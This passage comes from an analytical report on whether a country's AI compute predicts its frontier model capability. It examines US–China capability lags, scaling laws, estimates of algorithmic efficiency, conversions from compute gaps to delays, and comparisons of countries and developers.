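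Another reason for caution is that CAISI's role in government might lead it to favour tests on which American models do well. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and the president's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced an earlier study, quotes the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

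CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. It gave all models the same software tools and working budgets, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science benchmark to rule out mistakes in running the model. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt from the developer because scores were 5–10% lower without it. These precautions make deliberate selection unlikely, but they don't show that the benchmarks represent what people need from a frontier model.

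Public tests nevertheless show similar results. The cybersecurity challenges on which V4 Pro fell behind are public, and so is ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test in which models try to attack a browser component. CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute ran ExploitBench on Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In November 2025, CAISI also found an older Moonshot model half a percentage point behind GPT-5 on a test of general knowledge but 33 points behind on a public cybersecurity test. Chinese models seem to be weakest at long, many-step tasks, so an index that gives such tasks more weight will show a longer lag.

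A bigger weakness is that CAISI's figure changes easily. CAISI ran eight of the same tests on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Their scores differed by about two points or less on seven of them, and GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead on the eighth, in cybersecurity. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to an American model released in August 2025 and GLM-5.2 to one released in December. The July results also omit ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, so some of the fall from eight months to six may come from the change of tests.

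### Tuning to public benchmarks

Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its general ability. All developers have a reason to do this, but it distorts a comparison of countries only if one country's developers do it more than another's. Epoch AI thinks such a difference is plausible. It notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and warns that it may therefore have underestimated the lag.

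Kimi K3's results fit that suspicion. Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics benchmark on the list. When Epoch ran FrontierMath, its own difficult mathematics test, K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model. thezvi adds that Moonshot reported all its scores at maximum effort, a setting where K3 typically writes far more text per task than its American rivals in similar tests.

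Improving a model on a known test probably takes less compute than improving it in general. If Chinese developers tune their models more heavily for such tests, public benchmarks understate how much a shortage of compute reduces capability.

### Models kept unreleased

Indices mostly cover models that the public can use, and some developers withhold their strongest models. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. The company launched it on 7 April without a public release, and RANE notes that the Artificial Analysis ranking omits it. CAISI did test it, and it scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2.

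Leaving out Mythos makes the gap in points look too small and shortens the forward lag. The backward lag for K3 stays the same, because K3 scored well below Mythos and earlier frontier models had already passed K3's score. But it does depend on when developers finished those earlier models. If every American model spent six weeks in internal use before its launch, as Mythos did, and Chinese developers released theirs at once, all the published lags would be six weeks too short. Chinese developers may also hold models back, which would offset some of the error.

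### Which country a model belongs to

Epoch AI and CAISI both assign a model to its developer's country. This is easy for DeepSeek in China or Mistral in France, but harder for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. Epoch's December 2025 data list the Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, while its May 2026 data list them under the United States alone.

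This choice greatly affects Britain's measured capability. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in the December data, two points above OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If Gemini counts as British, Britain was level with the frontier at the end of 2025; otherwise, it has no model near the frontier.

A test of whether compute predicts capability should assign models and chips to countries by the same rule. If an analyst credited Britain with Gemini but counted only the chips on British soil, Britain would appear to have a frontier model and very little compute. That result would be spurious, because Google can train its models on chips in other countries. An analyst who credits Britain with Gemini should also credit it with the compute Google used to train the model.

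The same rule settles most cases of foreign hosting. A model that a Chinese developer trains on chips rented abroad counts as Chinese, so the matching chip count is the one that assigns chips to the country of the developer using them. Where the finished model runs doesn't matter. Fine-tuned models are harder to assign, because a firm that adapts another country's open-weight model adds some capability of its own but relies on training compute that someone else supplied.

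## How much of a model's performance its training compute explains

Even a perfect count of a country's chips would be a poor guide to its frontier capability if training compute explained little of a model's performance. Researchers have estimated how much it explains by training series of models under controlled conditions, comparing hundreds of released models, and tracking how much compute a given score requires each year. Their estimates range from about a third of performance to nearly all of it, partly because they are answering different questions.

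### Scaling laws

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for language models, which are formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The error, called loss, is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that comes next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revised the laws in 2022. Their formula is

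L = F + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text, measured in word fragments called tokens. F is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and researchers estimate A, B, a and b from experiments. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. The 2020 team advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Hoffmann's team found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much text. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute the 2020 team's mistake partly to the small size of the test models. They estimate that, at the scale of 2023 models, correcting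 it was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much compute.

If a developer splits its compute budget well between model size and training data, the avoidable part of the loss falls by a constant percentage each time compute grows tenfold. The drop is 30% with the exponent Hoffmann's team measured and 19% with the one Gundlach and colleagues measured on other data. Progress from compute alone is therefore predictable, but each further drop of the same percentage requires another tenfold increase in compute.

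Scaling laws predict loss, not scores on particular tasks, and each set of constants applies to one training method and one kind of data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still considers loss a good predictor of a model's strength after pretraining, when it learns to predict text. But loss does not reflect the later stages of training.

Benchmark scores are harder to predict, though compute sets a rough ceiling on them. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022–2026 to estimate the score that only the best models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. Ceilings fitted to older models held for newer ones on four of six benchmarks, with an error below 2%. In mathematics the ceiling kept rising, so newer models scored higher than older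 ones could with the same pretraining compute.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

Much of the recent progress comes from what developers do after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Since September 2024, developers have used this method to make reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This takes more compute each time someone uses the model, and that compute isn't counted in the model's training total.

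Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scores 133 on the index. DeepSeek-R1, which the company made by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model, came out 25 days later and scores 140. This gain required no new pretraining and exceeds a year's progress at the non-reasoning rate. R1 also scores slightly above GPT-4.5, the strongest non-reasoning model on Epoch's list, which OpenAI released five weeks after R1.

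Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. But reasoning may not explain all of the acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model was released, although such dates are imprecise.

Reasoning models cost more to use, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. A country short of chips may therefore be able to run a strong reasoning model for a few important tasks well before it can run one for millions of users.

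### What separates 809 models

The most direct attempt to measure compute's share is Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Their regression, a statistical method for dividing differences among possible causes, has the form

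ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the score after a correction for guessing. The period term captures improvements in method that every developer shares, and the developer term captures what one company does consistently better than others. The remainder is whatever is peculiar to a single model.

The estimated β is 0.79, which means that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. A score of 50% would rise to 69%, and a score of 90% would rise to 95%.

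| Sample | Models | Training compute | Period and developer | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| Ten major developers | 122 | 45% | 19% | 36% |

The developer accounts for most of the share attributed to period and developer. These percentages depend on how much compute varies in the sample. Models near the top of the range used 1,321 times as much compute as models near the bottom. Compute would explain much less in a group of models trained with similar amounts of it.

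Training compute leaves much of the variation in performance unexplained, even within one company. Among a major developer's models, those at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match those at the 90th. That gap is larger than a tenfold national advantage in chips. But a country's frontier capability depends on its best model rather than a typical one, and a country with several strong developers has several chances to produce a good model. The 41-fold spread therefore overstates the role of luck in national comparisons.

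Mertens and colleagues also report that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This figure rests on much less data, because it comes from applying the regression to just two models, Meta's Llama 2 70B (the top model of the first period) and GPT-4.5 (the top model of the last). The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5 from the first model to the second. Compute contributed +2.9, which is more than the whole increase. Shared methods contributed +0.7 and the developer +0.3, while the remainder was −1.3.

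OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Such estimates can be badly wrong. Kaplan writes that public estimates for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. If the true figure for GPT-4.5 were a tenth as large, and β stayed the same, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 and the odd negative remainder would shrink from −1.3 to −0.5. Compute would still be by far the largest contributor. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis excluding all models whose compute estimates came from this source, and again found that compute mattered most at the frontier.

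They left out reasoning models, which is a bigger limitation because every model that has set a new record on Epoch's index since September 2024 is a reasoning model. When they added ten early reasoning models, compute remained the most important factor at the frontier but mattered less than it had without them. The 80–90% figure therefore describes how developers reached the frontier up to early 2025, and the share is probably lower now.

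### Small models that match large ones

Compute explains much less about who can reach a level of performance that others have already passed. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro was Google's Flan UL2, trained with about 10²³·¹ FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with about 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth as much. If small developers are included, the reduction in compute is nearly 8,000-fold.

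Models released at about the same time can also differ widely in efficiency. In September 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-180B, and the French company Mistral released a model with about one twenty-fifth as many parameters. Both score about 112 points on Epoch's index, although the margins of error are wide.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same compute. The newer model, gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, did substantially better on a general-knowledge test than GPT-3, released in 2020. Epoch infers that methods became two to five times more efficient each year.

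Some of these savings depend on larger models. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a bigger model and then using distillation to restore its performance, so Minitron's total excludes the compute used to train the bigger model. Epoch AI cites an older case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.

### Effective compute and algorithmic progress

Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a developer gets from each unit of training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that efficiency. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given score, a developer who uses it to train with 10²⁵ FLOP has as much effective compute as one who uses the old method with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

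Ho and colleagues estimated the yearly gain from their capability index, using the equation

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

where C is capability, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. The models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe, so compute should explain the differences between them. The average was 0.168. They then found that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, which means that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of

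e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations imply factors of five and four, but Llama 3.1 implies 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Three families of four models each is a thin basis for a number on which so much depends.

Other estimates are lower or higher mainly because they measure different things. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach holds the data and the model's size fixed and finds a gain of only 1.6 times a year. That excludes better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times a year. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes reinforcement learning and other later training, is ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50.

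MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. It examines how quickly developers matched existing models with less compute, and finds gains of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. A LessWrong commenter objected that most of the effect comes from two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods, so later models could match them with far less. The objection is a good reason not to apply the 60-fold rate to the whole field, but the finding that developers matching an existing model sometimes save enormous amounts of compute still holds.

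| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Methods only, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Compute for equivalent performance | 2–6× |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models on a capability index | 6× (1–50×) |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× (2–50×) |
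| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 16–60× |

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses published growth rates to divide AI progress between better software and more training compute. He attributes 46% to software, with a range of 31–71%, and Ho and colleagues' figures imply 52%. By either estimate, growth in training compute accounts for about half of the improvement over time. The other half comes from methods and data, which can spread between countries even when chips do not.

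### From a compute gap to a delay

The yearly growth of effective compute makes it possible to convert a compute gap into a delay. The calculation below combines published growth rates but does not come from any published study. Suppose that the follower uses the same methods as the leader but has 1/R as much training compute. Its effective compute today then equals the leader's at some earlier date, and

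months of delay = 12 × ln(R) ÷ ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for the training compute of notable models. If efficiency also grows sixfold, effective compute grows 24.6 times a year. With a tenfold gap, the delay is

12 × ln 10 ÷ ln 24.6 ≈ 8.6 months

If efficiency grows only threefold, the delay is about 11 months. The earlier calculation gave more than two years for a ninefold gap, but it assumed that efficiency did not improve and used the slower growth rate of the world's total computing capacity.

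| Ratio of training compute | No efficiency gain | 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 10.7 months | 6.0 months | 4.7 months | 4.0 months |
| 6 | 15.2 months | 8.6 months | 6.7 months | 5.8 months |
| 10 | 19.6 months | 11.0 months | 8.6 months | 7.4 months |
| 18 | 24.6 months | 13.8 months | 10.8 months | 9.3 months |

The top row uses Parrack's ratio for two leading laboratories. The other rows use the middle and ends of Pilz and Khan's range for the American lead over China. Most of the delays in the last three columns are close to, or a few months longer than, the lags of four to eight months that CAISI, Epoch AI and scaling01 measured. Converting the compute ratios into delays removes most of the discrepancy between China's large compute gap and its small capability lag.

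That is encouraging but not strong confirmation, because the efficiency rate is so uncertain. Across Epoch AI's range of two to 50 times a year, a tenfold gap in compute could mean a delay of five to 13 months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively puts the total growth of effective compute at ten times a year, which would make the delay 12 months.

Ho and colleagues' results allow a check that does not require separate growth rates for compute and efficiency. With k at 0.168, a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to a difference of 0.39 units of capability. The frontier has advanced by 0.55 units a year, so it gains that much in 8.4 months. The lowest and highest values of k from the Llama models give six and ten months, a much narrower range. At the faster pace that Ho and colleagues found after April 2024, the central figure falls to 6.7 months.

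### How far the assumptions hold

The conversion assumes that both countries' developers use equally efficient methods. At the central growth rate of 24.6, a follower's lag grows by 2.6 months if its methods are half as efficient as the leader's, and shrinks by the same amount if they are twice as efficient.

The developer terms in Mertens and colleagues' regression can be converted into multiples of small developers' efficiency. Among Chinese developers, the multiple is 2.3 for DeepSeek, about 7 for Alibaba's Qwen and about 23 for 01.AI. Among American developers, it is about 5 for Meta, 6 for Google, 10 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft. The two countries' ranges overlap too much to show a clear national advantage. OpenAI's figure is also too imprecise to distinguish from 1.

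Among the 61 largest models from major developers, however, which are more relevant to the frontier, OpenAI's methods appear about four times as efficient as DeepSeek's. That difference would add more than five months to a Chinese delay. The estimate relies on few models and uncertain figures for OpenAI's compute, so it is only weak evidence of an American lead in methods. If outsiders have overestimated OpenAI's compute, its efficiency advantage is larger than estimated.

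Methods also spread quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and by January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than both on Epoch's index. A new method could therefore give American developers a large temporary advantage without changing the average lag much.

The assumption that both countries use the same share of their chips for their largest training run is weaker, because a country with few chips can concentrate them. If the follower uses twice the leader's share, a tenfold gap in holdings becomes a fivefold gap in training compute, and the predicted lag falls from 8.6 months to six. A measured lag of seven months implies a training-compute ratio of about 6.5 if efficiency grows sixfold a year, or 4.3 if it grows threefold. Both ratios are below the national ratio of about ten and above Parrack's laboratory ratio of 3.5. Chinese developers may therefore be concentrating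 their compute, though distillation would produce the same pattern.

Growth in the leader's training compute may also have slowed. Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute. If training compute stays flat while efficiency grows tenfold a year, a tenfold compute gap means a delay of 12 months. In that case, more of the leader's additional chips are probably going into experiments and serving users, which the formula leaves out.

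Finally, the conversion assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models of two designs, the transformer, which underlies modern language models, and the older LSTM. They found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they attribute 88% of the efficiency gains since 2012, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and the 2022 correction of the scaling laws. Both changes help developers more when they have more compute.

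If new methods worked the same way, a country with fewer chips would benefit less from each discovery. Epoch AI reports that the transformer's advantage in these experiments rose from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute would get about 2.6 times less benefit from the transformer. The tenfold compute gap would then be equivalent to a 26-fold one, and the delay would grow from 8.6 months to about 12.

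This is probably close to the worst case. Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped about equally at every size, and developers in every country already use transformers. The extrapolation is also very long, since the largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that better data seems to explain the recent gains more easily than scale does, because capabilities kept rising while training compute barely grew.

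## Comparisons across countries and developers

The delays calculated above are for one pair of countries. If compute predicts frontier capability in general, the same pattern should appear across many countries and among developers within a country. Most countries have no model on any capability index, so the usual substitute is a count of notable models. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

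### Ten economies

The table compares those counts with shares of known cluster performance in May 2025, from Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*. Epoch treats the European Union as one unit. It names only the top five, so the last five economies all have less than Japan's 1.4% and are treated as tied on compute. Tied economies receive the average of the ranks they occupy.

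| Economy | Share of known compute | Compute rank | Notable models, 2025 | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 74.5% | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| China | 14.1% | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| European Union | 4.8% | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Norway | 1.8% | 4 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Japan | 1.4% | 5 | 0 | 8.5 |
| South Korea | under 1.4% | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | under 1.4% | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Canada | under 1.4% | 8 | 1 | 5 |
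| United Arab Emirates | under 1.4% | 8 | 0 | 8.5 |
| India | under 1.4% | 8 | 0 | 8.5 |

Norway's count of zero is fairly certain, because Stanford HAI counts only two European models, one British and one French. Japan, the United Arab Emirates and India probably had none either, because they are missing from a chart that includes places with a single model. However, the chart covers only selected places, and its country totals leave out at least six of the year's 95 notable models.

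Across all ten economies, the rank correlation between compute and number of models is 0.46, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). Without the United States and China it is −0.19, so among the other eight, those with more compute did not tend to have more models. Crediting Britain with all 12 of Google's models, because Google DeepMind is based in London, changes the figures only to 0.42 and −0.26.

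Ten economies are so few that they leave both correlations uncertain, with rough 95% intervals of −0.2 to 0.8 for the first and −0.8 to 0.6 for the second. The correlations also depend on which countries are included. Adding ten countries with no AI clusters and no notable models would raise them to 0.70 and 0.53. Those countries would support the claim that compute is necessary, but they would not help show whether a country with 2% of the world's compute does better than one with 1%.

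Bad compute data can hide the relationship between compute and model counts, even among the leading countries. Across the top seven countries in the TRG Datacenters ranking, which includes planned sites, the correlation between the two is only 0.04.

Several countries have enough chips to train a notable model but apparently have not. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 8,192 working H100s at one Indian cloud company. At 40% of their rated speed, they could perform 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is well short of the largest recent training runs but enough for a substantial model. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that the Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the AI investment that governments have disclosed for national projects, yet neither is on Stanford's chart. These cases count against the claim that compute predicts how countries rank in capability.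 However, some of these countries also host chips for foreign firms, so counting compute by who uses it would probably rank them lower.

Following the same two countries over time avoids the problem that countries differ in ways other than compute. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) adds up the compute in known clusters each month. It puts the United States and China level at the start of 2020, with an American advantage of 1.6 to one at the end of 2022, 4.5 to one a year later, and 2.6 to one at the end of 2024. China's lag in AI capability peaked at 14 months in May 2024, five months after the 4.5-to-one figure, which fits the idea that chips affect models after a delay. But China's recorded compute doubled in March 2024, so a few newly found sites can create or remove such a pattern.

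### Models per unit of compute

On the customs estimate, the United States produced 50 notable models with 72% of the world's compute, or 0.7 for each percentage point. China produced 30 with about 10%, or three for each point. China therefore produced about 4.3 times as many models per unit of compute. The calculation reduces to

(30 ÷ 50) × (American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

so the result depends directly on which compute ratio an analyst uses.

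| Measure of compute | American lead | China's models per unit, relative to America's |
|---|---|---|
| By location, end of 2026 (Pilz and Khan) | 11 | 6.6 |
| By user's home country, end of 2026 (Pilz and Khan) | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| Customs estimate, since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| Known clusters, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Known clusters, December 2024 (Federal Reserve) | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The later measures give China the higher figures, partly because of when the chips were counted. Developers trained the models of 2025 on chips installed by then, mostly in 2024 and 2025, but a count from late 2026 includes many chips that arrived afterwards. This skews the comparison because the American stock has grown faster. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("US holds over 70% of global AI compute, widening its gap with China") that the American share of newly acquired compute reached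 78% in the first half of 2026. Late counts therefore exaggerate how much China achieved with the chips it had. A better denominator would be chip-hours used in the year or so before each model's release, but nobody publishes that figure by country.

The comparison also depends on whether a country's share is measured in chips or compute. According to 何, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, because it relies on slower chips. Dividing its number of models by its share of chips instead of compute would lower the result from three models per percentage point to 1.7.

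The numerator has a different weakness because it counts every model equally. Stanford HAI credits the South Korean firm LG AI Research with four notable models in 2025, the same number as DeepSeek. Alibaba had 11 and Anthropic seven, though Anthropic's best model was stronger than Alibaba's. A developer that releases many variants scores higher than one that puts the same effort into a single flagship. A model with authors in two countries also counts once for each country. China's advantage in models per unit of compute is therefore compatible with its best model being six or eight months behind.

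Some analysts have made the same calculation using model quality instead of the number of models. 虎嗅网's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026) ("American AI experts visit Chinese laboratories") describes visits to 14 Chinese AI and robotics developers. It estimates that China has an eighth of America's usable compute and that its models are six to eight months behind. The visitors had expected a lag of more than two years and concluded that Chinese laboratories get four to seven times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict.

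That conclusion is probably too strong. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the delay formula in the previous section gives only 7.8 months for an eightfold compute gap, even when both countries use equally good methods. Distillation could explain part of whatever remains. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that American federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts do not think this is the only reason the gap is narrowing.

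### Models selected for their cost

The counts of notable models come from Epoch AI's database, and compute influences which models enter it. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can qualify through citations, a large number of users, historical importance or the best result on a recognised benchmark. It can also qualify on training cost alone, if that cost is at least $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. When a family contains many related models, Epoch prefers to list the one that used the most compute.

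A correlation between compute and notable models is therefore partly circular. A country with many chips can add to its count just by training expensive models, while a country with few chips needs models that are popular, influential or record-breaking. Under the 1% rule, the cost needed to qualify also rises as the leaders spend more. The effect is limited, since Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models probably trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. An analyst could remove the circularity by dropping every model that counts as notable only because of its cost.

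Other common counts are worse. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* includes only models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. The table of ten economies leaves it out because comparing it with national compute would largely compare compute with compute. The same objection applies to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, which adds up the training compute of notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

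Stanford HAI notes that when a developer discloses too little to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch sometimes infers it from benchmark scores. Using that estimate to explain the model's benchmark scores would also be circular, because Epoch's method already assumes a relationship between the two.

Selecting models by cost should raise the correlation, but it is still slightly negative among the eight economies below China. Their chips therefore did not even yield many models that were notable for their expense.

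### Income as a common cause

GDP predicts a country's number of notable models about as well as compute does. Across the ten economies, the rank correlation with notable models is about 0.5 for GDP and 0.46 for compute. Without the United States and China, the GDP correlation falls to about 0.1. Both correlations arise mostly because these two countries have by far the most models, as well as very large economies and a great many chips.

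Countries with a higher GDP also tend to have more public computing capacity, according to *Estimating public cluster FLOPS vs. GDP* (Raffel, 2026), which lists about 80 public clusters that mainly serve academics and other researchers. Finland, Switzerland, Italy, Germany and the United States have unusually large amounts for their GDP, which allows a crude test of whether compute helps once GDP is taken into account. Of the five, only the United States had a notable model in 2025, since Europe's two came from Britain and France.

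The test provides little evidence about commercial compute, because public clusters are small and divided among many users. Raffel estimates that C$980 million of planned Canadian funding might buy 10,000 Nvidia B200 chips, about 1.3% of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Universities also rarely produce notable models. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025 to industry, one to academia, and the rest to collaborations and other organisations.

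Company revenue may be a more direct common cause of compute and capability than GDP. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together get about 10% as much revenue from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. That ratio is similar to the compute ratio, as expected if firms buy chips in proportion to their revenue.

### Compute and models inside each country

Developers in one country face similar laws, salaries and chip prices, so comparing them removes some of these complications. The best public estimates of their compute use are in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), though Epoch AI warns that they are more tentative than its usual data. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory together probably used less than half.

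The table adds two Chinese developers from Pilz and Khan, who project about 350,000 B300-equivalents for ByteDance's Seed team and 35,000 for DeepSeek. At 2.5 H100s to one B300, these come to 875,000 and 87,500 H100-equivalents. The Chinese figures are for a later date, so only developers in the same country can be compared fairly.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | Notable models, 2025 |
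|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | just under 2 million | 12 (all of Google) |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 19 |
| Meta's frontier laboratory | less than OpenAI | 3 |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 7 |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | 5 |
| ByteDance's Seed team | 875,000 (projected) | 3 (all of ByteDance) |
| DeepSeek | 87,500 (projected) | 4 |

The five American developers rank in roughly the same order by compute as by number of models, with Meta the main exception. Google DeepMind and OpenAI are at the top of both rankings. Google and OpenAI also led Epoch's capability index at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* concludes that they probably led on compute that year.

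Compute predicted capability less well in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the government's cybersecurity tests, although a few months earlier an internal OpenAI memo had put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at about 70% of OpenAI's. This is weak evidence against compute as a predictor, because at the growth rates used earlier, a gap that small equals little more than a month of progress.

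Meta's position is harder to explain by compute. It owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented from all its suppliers. Perhaps half of Meta's chips were used to select posts and ads for its social networks in mid-2025, but the rest would still have been as many as a frontier developer holds. Yet Epoch AI described Meta in May 2026 as still spending heavily to catch up, and in July Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis average, ahead of every model from Google, Meta and xAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also own very large numbers of chips, but they rent much of their capacity to other firms, and none of them is among the 20 developers of notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025.

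The reversal in China is larger. DeepSeek has a tenth of the compute projected for ByteDance's Seed team, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested by May 2026. Two months earlier, Arena's voters had preferred a ByteDance model, Dola-Seed-2.0, so the ranking depends on the test and the date. Even a tie would be hard to explain from compute alone, because a tenfold gap corresponds to a lag of more than eight months under the delay formula.

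Compute can also move between developers after one has fallen behind. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, from $9 billion to $30 billion. A comparison made after the deal would show that Anthropic had better models and more compute, but it had the better models before it gained the extra compute.

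### Why national totals say little about the best model

A country's best model comes from one developer, so the amount of compute that developer can use matters most. The forecasting group AI Futures Project makes this argument to explain why, in its scenario, China trails by only three to six months despite having a fifth of America's compute. In the scenario, China gathers two-thirds of its chips into a single national effort, while American chips stay divided among competing firms. The leading American project therefore has only 1.5 to two times as much compute as the leading Chinese one.

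The same reasoning works with newer figures. Suppose China has 10% of the world's compute and OpenAI uses 10–15%. If one Chinese project had two-thirds of the national total, OpenAI would use 1.5 to 2.2 times as much compute as that project, and the delay formula would give a lag of 1.5 to 3 months. If China's share of world compute stayed the same but its leading developer had only a tenth of the national total, OpenAI would use 10 to 15 times as much as that developer, and the lag would be nine to ten months.

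China today looks more like the second case. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese developers. Spreading compute across more developers gives a country more chances at an unusually good recipe, and the 41-fold spread in efficiency reported by Mertens and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the benefit. If the logarithm of efficiency follows a bell curve, the best of 12 attempts will typically be about three times as efficient as the best of three. Splitting the same chips among 12 developers instead of three leaves each with a quarter as much compute, so the efficiency gain would offset most of the loss. The true gain is probably smaller, since frontier developers copy one another and their methods vary less than those of the whole sample.

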